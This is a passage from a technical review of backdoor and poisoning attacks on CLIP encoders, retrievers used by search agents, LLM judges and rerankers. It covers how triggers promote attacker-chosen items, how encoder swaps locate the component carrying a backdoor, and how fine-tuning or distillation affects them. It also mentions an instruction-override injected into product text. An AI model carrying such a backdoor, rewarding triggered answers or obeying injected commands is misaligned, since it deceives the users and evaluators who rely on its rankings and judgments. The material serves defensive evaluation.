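The multiplication can give a result that is too high or too low. Instruction override adds a fixed command to the product description, telling the model to ignore its task. This text made the description a worse match for the shopper's query, so only 68% of the altered products reached the reranker. Of those, 37.5% reached the final five, compared with 73.5% when retrieval was fixed. The language model recommended 69% of the products that got that far. Multiplying these three rates (0.68 × 0.375 × 0.69) gives the measured 17.5%, because each rate covers only the items that the previous stage passed on.

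CORE-reason did better than predicted. It uses a language model to write persuasive text, which tends to repeat the shopper's query, and that repetition raises the text's retrieval score.

Yin and colleagues found that, with retrieval fixed, adding a reranker raised the average success of the seven attacks by 16.5 percentage points because it moved the altered products up the list. Keeping only the top five products then lowered the average by 4.6 points. For one attack, TAP, this step lowered success by 17 points because the reranker often ranked its product between 6th and 10th.

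### CLIP as a search engine and a reranker

The strongest evidence on backdoors in these roles comes from Xiang and colleagues' tests on COCO. The queries come from captions that people wrote, whereas the earlier tests of BadTextTower, the attack on the text encoder, used template sentences. The COCO tests therefore also check whether the trigger works with varied wording. The search test runs the 200 car queries against the whole pool of 5,000 pictures, 250 of which show aeroplanes, and the reranking test uses the fixed lists of ten. The table shows how much the trigger changes each hit rate.

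| Attack | Search, H@1 | Search, H@5 | Reranking, H@1 | Reranking, H@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadTextTower | +0.525 | +1.000 | +0.890 | +0.815 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.000 | +0.005 | −0.020 | −0.115 |
| Each of the four image-triggered attacks | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Xiang and colleagues report only the changes here, but the starting values for BadTextTower can be worked out from them. The hit rate for the first five results rose by 1.000, which is possible only if no car query returned an aeroplane there without the trigger and every query did with it. An aeroplane came first for 105 of the 200 triggered queries and mostly second or third for the rest, judging by the gain of 0.718 in mean reciprocal rank. In reranking, the starting H@1 was at most 0.11, so neither test has the ceiling effect that spoiled some of the other DIFE results.

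The attack puts an aeroplane first more often in reranking than in search. One likely reason is that it has only nine competitors in a reranking list, compared with 4,750 in the search. The difference in how often it ranks first matters to an adopter whose system acts on a single result. Someone browsing a page of results would see an aeroplane after every triggered query, but a program that took only the top result would get one about half the time.

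ToxicTextCLIP had almost no effect on search. In reranking, its trigger pushed the aeroplane out of the top five for a net 23 of the 200 queries. In one example, the aeroplane fell from first to third.

The zeros in the bottom row are better read as empty cells, since BadEncoder, contrastive poisoning and the two BadCLIPs all need an image trigger. All four also score exactly zero on every measure, including mean reciprocal rank to four decimal places, whereas adding a word to 200 queries would almost certainly move some picture by a place or two. Even ToxicTextCLIP, which had a negligible effect on search, changed the mean reciprocal rank by −0.0024.

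Xiang and colleagues describe BadTextTower as "the only checkpoint with large positive exposure" across these tests. The results match that description, but only one of the other five checkpoints had a trigger that could enter the system, and that checkpoint was a weak reproduction of the original attack.

### CLIP as a selector

Xiang and colleagues ran two selection tests. The first used 1,005 groups of ten CIFAR-10 pictures, with two targets in each group. The second used 500 groups of six pictures generated by a clean copy of Stable Diffusion, with one target in each group. The pictures existed before CLIP scored them, so a poisoned selector could affect only which picture was chosen. The table shows how often each selector picked a target, with the change from clean CLIP in percentage points.

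| Selector | CIFAR-10 pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CLIP | 38.4% | 24.8% |
| BadTextTower | 100% (+61.6) | 100% (+75.2) |
| BadEncoder | 33.5% (−4.9) | 25.6% (+0.8) |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 23.1% (−15.3) | 15.6% (−9.2) |
| Contrastive poisoning | 35.3% (−3.1) | 11.2% (−13.6) |
| BadCLIP (Bai and colleagues) | 35.3% (−3.1) | 24.6% (−0.2) |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 13.6% (−24.8) | 6.2% (−18.6) |

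BadTextTower picked a target in every group of both tests, so both gains are the largest possible. The gain is larger on generated pictures only because clean CLIP picked targets less often there. The difference does not show that the attack is stronger in one setting than in the other.

The other rows mostly measure drift, because the test compares each poisoned model with clean CLIP and contains no image trigger. For Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, the drift was even larger on the CIFAR-10 pictures (−15.3 points) than on the generated ones. BadEncoder's +0.8 on generated pictures is a difference of four groups out of 500.

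Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so a selector that used CLIP alone should have made the same choices as one using clean CLIP. The change of −3.1 points suggests that the selector also included some of the attack's learned prompts.

The clean selector's score may explain why drift has such a large effect. Clean CLIP chose a target more often than random picking would, which is in 20% of the CIFAR-10 groups and 17% of the generated ones. Given a query about a car, a good selector would rarely pick an aeroplane from a group that contained a car, so many groups probably held no good match for the query. When all the matches are poor, a small change in the weights can change which one the selector picks.

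For the two attacks with text triggers, the reported change mixes drift with the trigger's effect. The double difference would separate them, but it requires the poisoned selectors' choices on clean queries, which the results do not include. Drift is unlikely to explain much of BadTextTower's change, since the same model without its trigger never put an aeroplane in the first five results for a car query on COCO. There is no such evidence for ToxicTextCLIP, so its change of −24.8 could come from the trigger, drift or both.

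### A backdoored retriever in a search agent

A search agent is a language model that writes a query, reads the passages a retriever returns, and decides whether to search again or answer. A backdoored retriever can therefore influence the agent's next query as well as the evidence for its answer.

Xu, Hua and Xiao, in *Backdoor in the Loop* (September 2026), studied an attacker who publishes a poisoned retriever but cannot change the agent or add anything to the collection, which is a copy of Wikipedia. In one attack, a trigger word in the user's question makes the retriever return an existing article about Pavia Cathedral, whatever the question is about. The researchers tested two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. The agent saw the top three passages in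 each round.

| Questions and retriever | Exactly right, no trigger | Exactly right, with trigger | Target returned in every round, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 44.6% | 19.2% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 44.8% | 18.3% | 99.8% |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 63.5% | 42.7% | 100% |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 64.1% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

Measured by retrieval, the attack is close to perfect, but it affects the final answers less. On TriviaQA, the agent kept about two-thirds of its original accuracy even though the cathedral article turned up in practically every search. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent can ignore an irrelevant passage, find the evidence in a later round or answer from what it already knows. The article also filled only one of the three places in the results, so useful passages could still appear beside it. Accuracy fell further on HotpotQA, presumably because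 a model is less likely to know several linked facts than a single one.

The results do not show that an attacker could dictate the answer. The article is unrelated to the questions, and the evaluation counted wrong answers without checking whether any used the article. An attacker who found an existing article that misled readers about a particular subject might do more harm, but this would need to be tested separately.

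The trigger lasted through every round because the retriever receives the user's original question joined to the agent's latest query. If the system sent only the agent's query, the trigger might disappear as soon as the agent rephrased the question. An evaluator should therefore record the exact text that reaches the retriever.

A user can also activate this backdoor by accident, because the trigger is an ordinary English word. Xu and colleagues collected 90 unaltered questions that contained the word and ran them through retrievers with a second backdoor, which promotes irrelevant passages over useful ones. F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer, was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers. The sample is small, but the comparison is a good one because the original retrievers were given the same questions, including the trigger word, and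 still supported much better answers.

Their third backdoor makes the agent keep searching. At its strongest setting, the trigger increased the number of rounds by 78% to 88% and the time to an answer by 80% to 126%. The answers also got worse, but an evaluator who scored only the answers would miss the extra rounds and time. The cathedral attack had a similar but milder effect, adding roughly one round per question, although its training did not aim for this.

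### A backdoored judge

The attacks above all put the text trigger in the query, but *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts it in the candidate answer. A judge is a language model that grades other models' answers, by scoring each one or choosing the better of two. Companies use judges to rank models, and a selector can use one to pick the best of several answers. The attacker controls both the judge and one of the models it grades. They train that model to include the trigger in every answer, and the judge to reward the trigger.

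In the main experiment, the judge was an open 7-billion-parameter model with 10% of its training examples poisoned. It scored answers to 80 prompts from 1 to 5. The table shows the results when the trigger was a rare word.

| What the attacker controls in the poisoned examples | Mean score before | Mean score after | Answers with top score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
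| The text and the scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| The text, the scores and the choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

The last row corresponds to an attacker who publishes a finished judge. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the attacker's answers an average of 1.61, so their quality does not explain the score of 4.90. The paper describes the "before" column inconsistently. The text says a clean judge scored answers that already contained the trigger, while a caption describes both models as clean. The setup described in the text would properly control for the trigger's ordinary effect, but the score rose by more than three points, so the conclusion hardly depends on which description is correct.

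A high score from this kind of judge does not guarantee that the attacker would win a direct comparison. Tong and colleagues trained a second set of judges to choose between two answers, using the same three triggers. The table covers the attacker with full control.

| Trigger in the answer | Top score from a scoring judge | Wins with a comparing judge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 93.8% | 22.5% → 95.0% |
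| Writing style | 62.5% | 21.2% → 10.0% |
| Sentence structure | 87.5% | 21.2% → 6.25% |

Two of the three triggers worked when judges scored answers but had the opposite of the intended effect when judges compared them. The scoring and comparing judges were trained separately, so this doesn't show one checkpoint behaving differently in two roles. The poisoning also damaged the comparing judges. With the style and structure triggers, their agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell from about 77% to about 45%, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Even so, the results show that we can't assume a trigger that works in one format will work in the other.

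The same approach works on a text reranker. Tong and colleagues poisoned 20,000 of the 200,000 passages used to train a small BERT model, and tested it on 6,980 queries. The passage with the trigger ranked first for 96.9% of queries, compared with 0.7% in the clean condition. The attack had a smaller effect on their third example, a filter that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, where the attack success rate rose from 45% to 83%.

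Adopters usually check a judge before use by comparing its scores with trusted ratings over many prompts. This check can miss poor selection even when nobody has tampered with the judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a clean judge pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings, which many teams would accept. However, it picked the best answer for only 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random guessing, and achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice.

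Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Both the judge and the reference gave low marks to all the answers to some prompts and high marks to all the answers to others, which does not help in choosing between four answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the test, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

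A backdoor would be even harder to detect this way, since the judge can agree with the reference on every clean answer and still give a higher score to any answer that contains the trigger. Ties also help the attacker, because when several answers share the top score, a trigger that raises one answer's score by a single step determines which is selected. The judge in this study used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs it graded.

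### Triggers in the query and triggers in the candidate

Let s(q, c) be the score of candidate c for query q, and let τ be the trigger. With the trigger in the query, a target $c^{*}$ beats another candidate c if

$$s(q\oplus\tau,\,c^{*})>s(q\oplus\tau,\,c)$$

With the trigger in the attacker's own candidate $c_a$, the condition is

$$s(q,\,c_a\oplus\tau)>s(q,\,c)$$

A trigger in the query can change every candidate's score, but it changes their order only if it moves some scores more than others. BadTextTower does this by moving the query towards pictures of aeroplanes in particular. Tong and colleagues also tried putting the trigger in the judge's instruction or grading rubric. The share of top scores was 60% with the trigger in the instruction and 67.5% with it in the rubric, compared with 93.75% with it in the answer. But an instruction or rubric applies to every answer. If the judge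 gave them all five out of five, they would tie and the attacker would gain nothing from the comparison. A trigger in one candidate raises only that candidate's score, at least when the judge scores each answer separately.

A query trigger can promote an item that is already in the collection, as the cathedral attack did. For a candidate trigger, the attacker has to supply the item, like the planted pictures discussed earlier, and that item has to get through the earlier stages. The trigger itself may make this harder. Yin and colleagues' instruction-override text strongly influenced the reranker when retrieval was fixed, but it kept many products from being retrieved.

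DIFE's selection card allows triggers only in the query, which rules out the most natural test for BadEncoder, contrastive poisoning and Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP. An evaluator could add the patch to one picture in each group and count how often the selector picks it. The reference conditions would be the same as in the planted-picture test, but with the same group instead of the same collection. The query should describe the attacker's target, because these attacks make a patched picture resemble the target and would not help it match an unrelated request. If the system selects among pictures it generated, the attacker would also need some control over the generator, much as Tong and colleagues' attacker controls one of the models the judge grades.

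## Finding which part of the model carries the backdoor

An adopter cannot test every use of a checkpoint, so it would help to know which component the backdoor acts through. This component is the carrier, which DIFE calls the "effective footprint". A system that never uses the carrier should be unaffected, and replacing the carrier with a clean copy should remove the backdoor.

The backdoor may be in a different component from the one that receives the trigger. *Under the Skin* describes an attack in which a picture passes through a clean image encoder and activates a backdoor in the language model behind it.

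### Swapping encoders

Xiang and colleagues test which encoder carries the backdoor by combining encoders from clean CLIP and a poisoned checkpoint. They build all four possible pairs of image encoder and text encoder, then run the same test with the same trigger on each pair. If the backdoor works in both pairs that contain the poisoned checkpoint's image encoder and fails in the other two, the image encoder carries it.

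| Attack | Both clean | Poisoned image encoder only | Poisoned text encoder only | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |
| BadTextTower | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.9910 | 0.9910 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

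The first three rows show the fraction of triggered pictures classified as aeroplanes, so a clean pair scores about 0.1. The BadTextTower row shows the query hijack rate.

The outcome of the swap was certain in advance for BadEncoder and BadTextTower, because each attack alters only one encoder. BadEncoder, by Jia and colleagues, alters the image encoder, and BadTextTower alters the text encoder. Swapping the unaltered encoder exchanges two identical parts, so the swap here mainly confirms that the evaluator assembled the pairs correctly.

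The swap is more informative for contrastive poisoning and for Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, where training changed both encoders. Replacing only the text encoder changed the count by two or three pictures in 10,000. The poisoned text encoder therefore differs from the clean one but contributes almost nothing to the attack.

### Three ratios and their thresholds

To turn the four results into a label, let $a_{00}$ be the result with both encoders clean, $a_{10}$ with only the image encoder poisoned, $a_{01}$ with only the text encoder poisoned, and $a_{11}$ with both poisoned. Xiang and colleagues compute what may be called an image share, a text share and a joint share:

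$$S_{\text{image}}=\frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}},\qquad S_{\text{text}}=\frac{a_{01}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}},\qquad S_{\text{joint}}=\frac{a_{11}-\max(a_{10},a_{01})}{a_{11}-a_{00}}$$

The image share is the fraction of the full effect that the poisoned image encoder produces alone, and the text share is the fraction that the poisoned text encoder produces alone. The joint share is the fraction that requires both poisoned encoders.

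For BadEncoder, the full effect is 0.9998 − 0.0988 = 0.9010. The poisoned image encoder alone produces all of it, so the image share is 1. The text share is 0/0.9010 = 0, and the joint share is also 0.

An encoder is labelled the carrier only if the full effect is at least 0.05, its share exceeds 0.70, and that share is at least 0.20 larger than the next largest. The paper describes these thresholds as untuned sanity checks. The audit hardly tested them, since the winning share was at least 0.9999 in all four labelled cases and almost any threshold would have given the same result.

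ToxicTextCLIP shows why a minimum effect is needed. Its full effect is 0.0009 − 0.0013 = −0.0004, and each encoder alone gives −0.0002. All three shares are therefore 0.5, but they are ratios of negligible numbers and not evidence of an even split. Xiang and colleagues label this attack "weak", meaning they found no stable carrier.

But swapping encoders can locate a backdoor only if the test shows the backdoor's effect. The fully poisoned model scored 0.0009, the same as this attack's image–text retrieval score in the main results, so the swap presumably used that test, where the attack had no visible effect. Running the swap on the attack's native test, where it scored higher, might have shown which encoder carries the backdoor.

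The minimum also excludes attacks that rarely succeed but still matter. A backdoor that raised the target rate from zero to 4% would count as weak, although an attacker who could try many times would probably succeed.

### When both encoders matter

The three shares don't have to add up to 1, and they can hide how two encoders work together. The rates in this table are invented.

| Case | $a_{00}$ | $a_{10}$ | $a_{01}$ | $a_{11}$ | Image, text and joint shares | Interaction |
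|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either encoder is enough | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.90 |
| Each encoder adds half | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Both encoders are needed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 1 | +0.90 |

In the top row, DIFE's rule identifies no carrier because the two encoders' scores differ by less than 0.20. Yet this backdoor is the hardest of the three to remove, since replacing one encoder with a clean copy would leave it fully working.

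The last column comes from a method in Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*. It measures how far the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

$$I=a_{11}-a_{10}-a_{01}+a_{00}$$

A negative value means that the two parts duplicate or obstruct each other, and a positive value means that they need each other. The method also gives each part a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what the part adds when it comes first and when it comes second. For the image encoder this is

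$$\phi_{\text{image}}=\tfrac12\left[(a_{10}-a_{00})+(a_{11}-a_{01})\right]$$

The two Shapley values always add up to the full effect. They are 0.45 each in all three rows of the table, so an evaluator also needs the interaction to tell the cases apart.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to triggers rather than encoders. They backdoored an image-editing model that takes a picture and a written instruction, using one trigger in the picture and another in the instruction. Across 18 combinations of triggers and poisoning methods, the text trigger contributed between 0.74 and 1.00 on their similarity scale, and the image trigger between 0.004 and 0.14. The interaction between the two triggers was negative in every combination. An evaluator who always used both triggers would have measured a strong attack without noticing that the text trigger caused nearly all of the effect.

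### Component repair

Bai and colleagues' version of BadCLIP consists of noise on the picture and an added prompt network, so it has no poisoned encoder to swap. Xiang and colleagues therefore use component repair, replacing one attack component at a time with its clean equivalent.

| What remains of the attack | Target success |
|---|---|
| Learned prompts and trigger | 1.0000 |
| Learned prompts only | 0.1002 |
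| Trigger only | 0.0998 |
| Neither | 0.1019 |

They conclude that the attack is "coupled", meaning it needs the combination. The trigger-only result is the useful one here, because any backdoor's success rate falls to chance without its trigger. The second row would therefore look much the same for BadEncoder, which carries its backdoor in a single encoder.

In an earlier and more revealing test, Bai and colleagues kept the prompt network in place and chose separately whether it and the image encoder received the clean picture or the triggered one. On average, the picture matched the target's caption best when both received the triggered one.

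The trigger's effect on the prompts matters mainly for new classes, so whether the attack needs the prompt network depends on which classes the evaluator tests. When the prompts are the same for every picture, the trigger can act only through the picture's embedding. That version of the attack still succeeded 95.31% of the time on classes from its own training data, but almost never on others.

With the prompt network in place, the full attack transfers to new data extremely well.

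| Use | Prompt network present | Attack's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten other datasets, after training on ImageNet | Yes | 99.98% |
| Four variants of ImageNet, including sketches | Yes | 99.92% |
| Retrieval with triggered pictures as queries, Flickr30K | Yes | 98.3% |
| Zero-shot classification, CIFAR-10 | No | 9.7% (chance) |
| Image–text retrieval in DIFE | No | 0.1% |

The first three scores come from Bai and colleagues and the last two from Xiang and colleagues. In the tests on other datasets, the target was still an ImageNet class, so the evaluators apparently added it to each new list of labels. An adopter's list might not contain it. Even so, this attack depends most on whether the adopter installs the prompt network, which they can check without running the model.

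### An inconsistent score

The main DIFE results also give this attack a score of 1.0000 for a classifier on frozen image features, but that score probably comes from the attack's native test and was put in that column by mistake. The paper's other tables describe the native test as "downstream classification" with the prompts and trigger together, and give a target success of 1.0000 and a clean accuracy of 97.92%. The interface card for a classifier on image features has nearly the same name, "downstream visual classification". If the score was misplaced, Xiang and colleagues have no evidence for their statement that the attack "remains fully exposed" when a system reuses the image features.

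The figure could still be right if the noise moved embeddings in a direction that a trained classifier uses and ordinary captions do not. An evaluator could settle this by training a classifier on clean CLIP's embeddings and testing it on pictures with the noise. If the noise fooled that classifier, the attack would threaten everyone who uses clean CLIP, even if they had installed nothing from the attacker.

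### How well the carrier predicts exposure

Xiang and colleagues use the carrier to predict which interfaces are exposed. An attack carried by the image encoder should work in systems that reuse that encoder, and one carried by the text encoder should work in systems driven by text queries. They report that the predictions matched the main results in all four cases. These four exclude ToxicTextCLIP and Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP, which they handled separately.

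Four cases are too few to show that the rule is reliable. A rule that is right with probability $p$ gets all four right with probability $p^4$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.47. The result is therefore compatible with a rule that is wrong about half the time, even if the four cases are independent.

The four attacks are also not very independent. Three are image-patch attacks on the same architecture with the same target, and the researchers built the fourth, BadTextTower, so that the text encoder would carry the backdoor. The predictions also had little chance of failing. For the patch attacks, most text-query tests are not applicable, and the swap used zero-shot classification, which is one of the results it was supposed to predict. The only clearly separate success for these attacks is the classifier on frozen features, which uses the same ten classes. The paper says the count is not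 an estimate of how well the rule would generalise.

Struppek and colleagues provide some independent support. They put their poisoned text encoder into an existing picture-search tool, which in effect paired it with a clean image encoder, and the backdoor worked in the examples they showed. Liu and Zhang's tests of vision-language models provide contrary evidence, because two attacks carried by the image encoder barely changed the detailed features that those models use. Knowing that a backdoor is in the image encoder may therefore not be enough to predict its effect in every system that reuses the encoder.

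### A text trigger carried by the image encoder

One checkpoint in the same paper appears to break the rule. In the control for BadTextTower, Xiang and colleagues trained only the image encoder and still reached a query hijack rate of 0.991.

They report no swap for this control, but the result follows from how they made it. Swapping its text encoder would change nothing, because that encoder is already clean. The hijack rate would be 0.001 with the clean image encoder and 0.991 with the altered one, so the image share would be 1. Under the rule, the image encoder would be the carrier, and systems that reuse only that encoder would be expected to be exposed.

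The prediction would be wrong because a trigger word cannot enter such a system. A classifier on this encoder's embeddings gave the target label only 0.31% of the time. The checkpoint is vulnerable to text queries. In targeted retrieval, the query with the trigger always returned an aeroplane first.

A system is therefore exposed only if it uses the carrier and the trigger can enter the system. In the four cases that matched, the trigger entered through the same encoder that carried the backdoor, so a rule based only on the carrier still gave the right answer.

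The control and BadTextTower have the same hijack rate, but their backdoors are in different parts of the model, so a high hijack rate alone does not show which part carries the backdoor. The control had a smaller gain in reranking than BadTextTower (0.215 against 0.965). Its trigger was also less selective, producing unwanted matches to other kinds of picture at a rate of 0.0116, against 0.0024 for BadTextTower.

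*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) found the same ambiguity with an attack without a trigger. It poisoned CLIP so that searches for sheep returned aeroplanes, then repeated the training with one or both encoders frozen.

| Encoders trained | Aeroplane in the top ten | Mean best rank |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 93.6% | 2.2 |
| Image encoder only | 92.0% | 3.0 |
| Text encoder only | 91.2% | 3.5 |
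| Neither | 3.2% | 47.9 |

Either encoder can learn the false association almost as well as both together. The rates are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests there were 125 queries, so the results for the two single-encoder versions differ by one query.

This kind of experiment shows where training can put a backdoor, but an evaluator needs a swap to find where the backdoor is in a model whose encoders were both free to change. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) illustrates the difference. In small language models, the backdoor normally depended mostly on the MLPs. When the researchers froze the MLPs during the attack, the models still learned a backdoor, though it was weaker and took 50% longer to train.

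### Looking inside a component

*Apple of Sodom* (2022) applied the same idea to smaller parts of a model. It split a backdoored sentence encoder into the layer that converts each word into numbers and the layers that process those numbers, then swapped each part with a clean model's. A plot of the embeddings of 200 sentences and their triggered copies showed that the processing layers carried the backdoor, but it does not give a success rate for each combination.

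Sometimes no particular set of neurons carries the backdoor. *ProjLens* (2026) studied backdoors in the adapter that connects LLaVA-1.5's image encoder to its language model and found no neurons dedicated to the trigger. The researchers then subtracted the adapter's old weights from its new ones and broke the difference into separate patterns of change. Removing a few of these patterns raised the model's utility score from 6.01% to 65.57%, and restoring a few raised the attack success rate from 0% to 89.1%. Testing both gives much better evidence than testing removal alone, because removal can also stop a backdoor by damaging something else it needs.

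Removal tests also need a random control. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched the adapter for suspicious channels, each of which produces one of a layer's output numbers, and reset them to their original values. For a patch backdoor in LLaVA-1.5, this cut the attack success rate on captions from 99.38% to 0.84%. But resetting randomly chosen channels cut it to 0.66%, so the repair's success does not show that the search found the channels carrying the backdoor. The choice of channels clearly mattered in a second model, Qwen3-VL, where resetting the selected channels cut the rate from 99.32% to 0.90%, while resetting random ones left it at 53.52%.

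Evaluators should be equally careful with methods that only observe a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with a backdoor that makes them answer in French. In late layers, some internal features scored high on a measure of their contribution to the output because they helped produce French words, but changing such a feature did not necessarily control the backdoor.

### When a swap is impossible or misleading

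A swap requires a clean model whose embeddings are compatible with the poisoned model's. DIFE's reproductions have one because they all start from OpenAI's weights. The original contrastive poisoning and ToxicTextCLIP models were trained from scratch, so OpenAI's encoders would not be compatible with them.

To see why, suppose that in the running example a separately trained model rotates every picture and caption embedding by a right angle, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Its own scores stay the same because the angles between its embeddings don't change. But a cat photograph at (0.98, 0.20) moves to (−0.20, 0.98). Its cosine with the old model's caption embeddings is now −0.20 for "a photo of a cat" and 0.43 for "a photo of a dog", so the mixed pair calls the cat a dog even though nobody has planted a backdoor.

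If the encoders in a mixed pair are incompatible, the pair will fail on clean inputs, and the backdoor will probably fail too. An evaluator might then conclude that the removed encoder had carried the backdoor. Evaluators can guard against this error by reporting each mixed pair's accuracy on clean inputs. Xiang and colleagues report only target success for their mixed pairs. Their encoders probably remained compatible, since they share a starting point, but clean accuracy would have confirmed this.

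Replacing the encoder can be misleading in the same way. The triggering picture in *Under the Skin* is designed for one image encoder. Installing a different encoder would probably stop the attack, which would wrongly suggest that the backdoor is in the original encoder when it is in the language model.

Some models have no suitable parts to swap. For example, a model that processes pictures and text together in the same layers has no separate image encoder. If the backdoor is executable code in the model's files, swapping weights may leave it in place. If a prompt network or adapter has been added, the evaluator can at least remove it and rerun the test. If neither a swap nor a removal is possible, the adopter has to test the complete system in each intended use, because there is no reliable way to infer the result for one use from the result for another.

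## Reuse that changes the model: fine-tuning, prompt learning, distillation and compression

Xiang and colleagues froze the weights of every checkpoint in the DIFE audit, but many adopters change the model they download. They adapt it to their own task, train a smaller model from it or compress it to fit their hardware, and the resulting backdoor may be weaker or stronger than the original.

Fine-tuning continues training the model on the adopter's own examples and can update every weight or only a few. LoRA, a popular version that needs less compute, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Prompt learning also leaves the model fixed and trains a prompt instead. Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP exploited this method for captions. For pictures, the learned prompt can be a border of pixels around every image.

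In distillation, the adopter trains a second model, the student, to give the same outputs as the first, the teacher, on a set of ordinary inputs. The student is usually smaller and takes less compute to run. Compression changes the weights directly. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, and pruning deletes weights or whole layers that seem to matter little. Adopters also merge two models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them.

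### Why clean training can weaken or strengthen a backdoor

The adopter's data normally contains no trigger, so it never directly teaches the model to keep or drop the backdoor. Training can still affect the backdoor because both tasks use the same weights. Let $L_b$ measure how badly the model carries out the backdoor, so that a low value means a strong attack. A step of clean fine-tuning moves the weights θ a small distance against $g_c$, the gradient of the adopter's own loss, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. With $g_b$ as the gradient of $L_b$ and η as the step size, the effect on the backdoor is approximately

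$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)-L_b(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, $L_b$ rises and the backdoor fades. If they are unrelated, $L_b$ barely changes, and if they point the same way, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how well the gradients agreed for two attacks on a language model. With a trigger made of rare words, the cosine between the gradients was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning cut the ASR from 100% to 70%. With their own attack, P-Trojan, the cosine was 0.60 and the ASR stayed at 100%. These results fit the general idea, but by the formula even a cosine of 0.20 should have strengthened the backdoor slightly. The formula covers only one small step, and Cui and colleagues measured the gradients at the model's last layer, not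 over all its weights. An adopter could not use this kind of measurement to predict how much of a backdoor will remain.

### Attacks that fade

Latent Backdoor, an attack from 2019, relies on the adopter freezing part of the model. Jin and colleagues cite the original result, in which the attack success rate (ASR) dropped from 99% to 0% when the adopter tuned all the layers. In their own test on RESISC, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes, Latent Backdoor had an ASR of 2.26% after full fine-tuning, close to the chance level of about 2.2%.

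Two other attacks in that test were strong at release but lost most of their effect. FAB fell from 97.25% to 22.40%, and NeuBA fell from 97.81% to 7.46%. NeuBA's remaining 7.46% is probably ordinary error. The attack has no target, so its score counts every wrong answer, and a fine-tuned model in this test gets about 7% of ordinary photographs wrong anyway.

Distillation can remove a backdoor even more completely. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored ImageNet classifiers and distilled each into a smaller student model using only clean images.

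| Trigger | ASR in the teacher | ASR in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.11% | 0.11% |
| Blended image (Blend) | 99.89% | 0.10% |
| Artificial reflection (Refool) | 97.73% | 0.80% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.98% | 0.09% |
| Pattern common in part of ordinary pictures | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| Pattern common in the broad structure of ordinary pictures | 100% | 96.65% |

With 1,000 classes, chance is 0.1%, so three of the first four backdoors disappeared and the reflection backdoor barely survived. The student copies the teacher's answers to the pictures it receives, and none of those pictures contained the artificial triggers, so it could not learn the teacher's response to them. The students also lost almost no accuracy, classifying between 70.37% and 70.97% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 70.5% for the student of a clean teacher.

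Distilling an encoder seems less reliable. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tested BadEncoder and a data-poisoning attack on four image datasets. Distillation reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 80.87% to 27.51% and lowered accuracy by 6.35%. Three of the four datasets have ten classes, where chance is about 10%, so a substantial part of the backdoor remained.

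An adopter who saves training time by starting from a copy of the poisoned encoder gives the student the backdoor before distillation begins. Han and colleagues got the best results by first fine-tuning the teacher on clean data and starting with a student that had already had some clean training.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *PAY ATTENTION TO THE TRIGGERS*, distilled six backdoored versions of the language model Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Each backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests. No student answered more than 5.7% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger. But five of the six teachers had answered only 10.3% to 36.7%, so their backdoors were already fairly weak before distillation. The sixth case is much better evidence that distillation weakens a backdoor, because the teacher answered 93.3% and its student only 2.0%.

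### Attacks that survive

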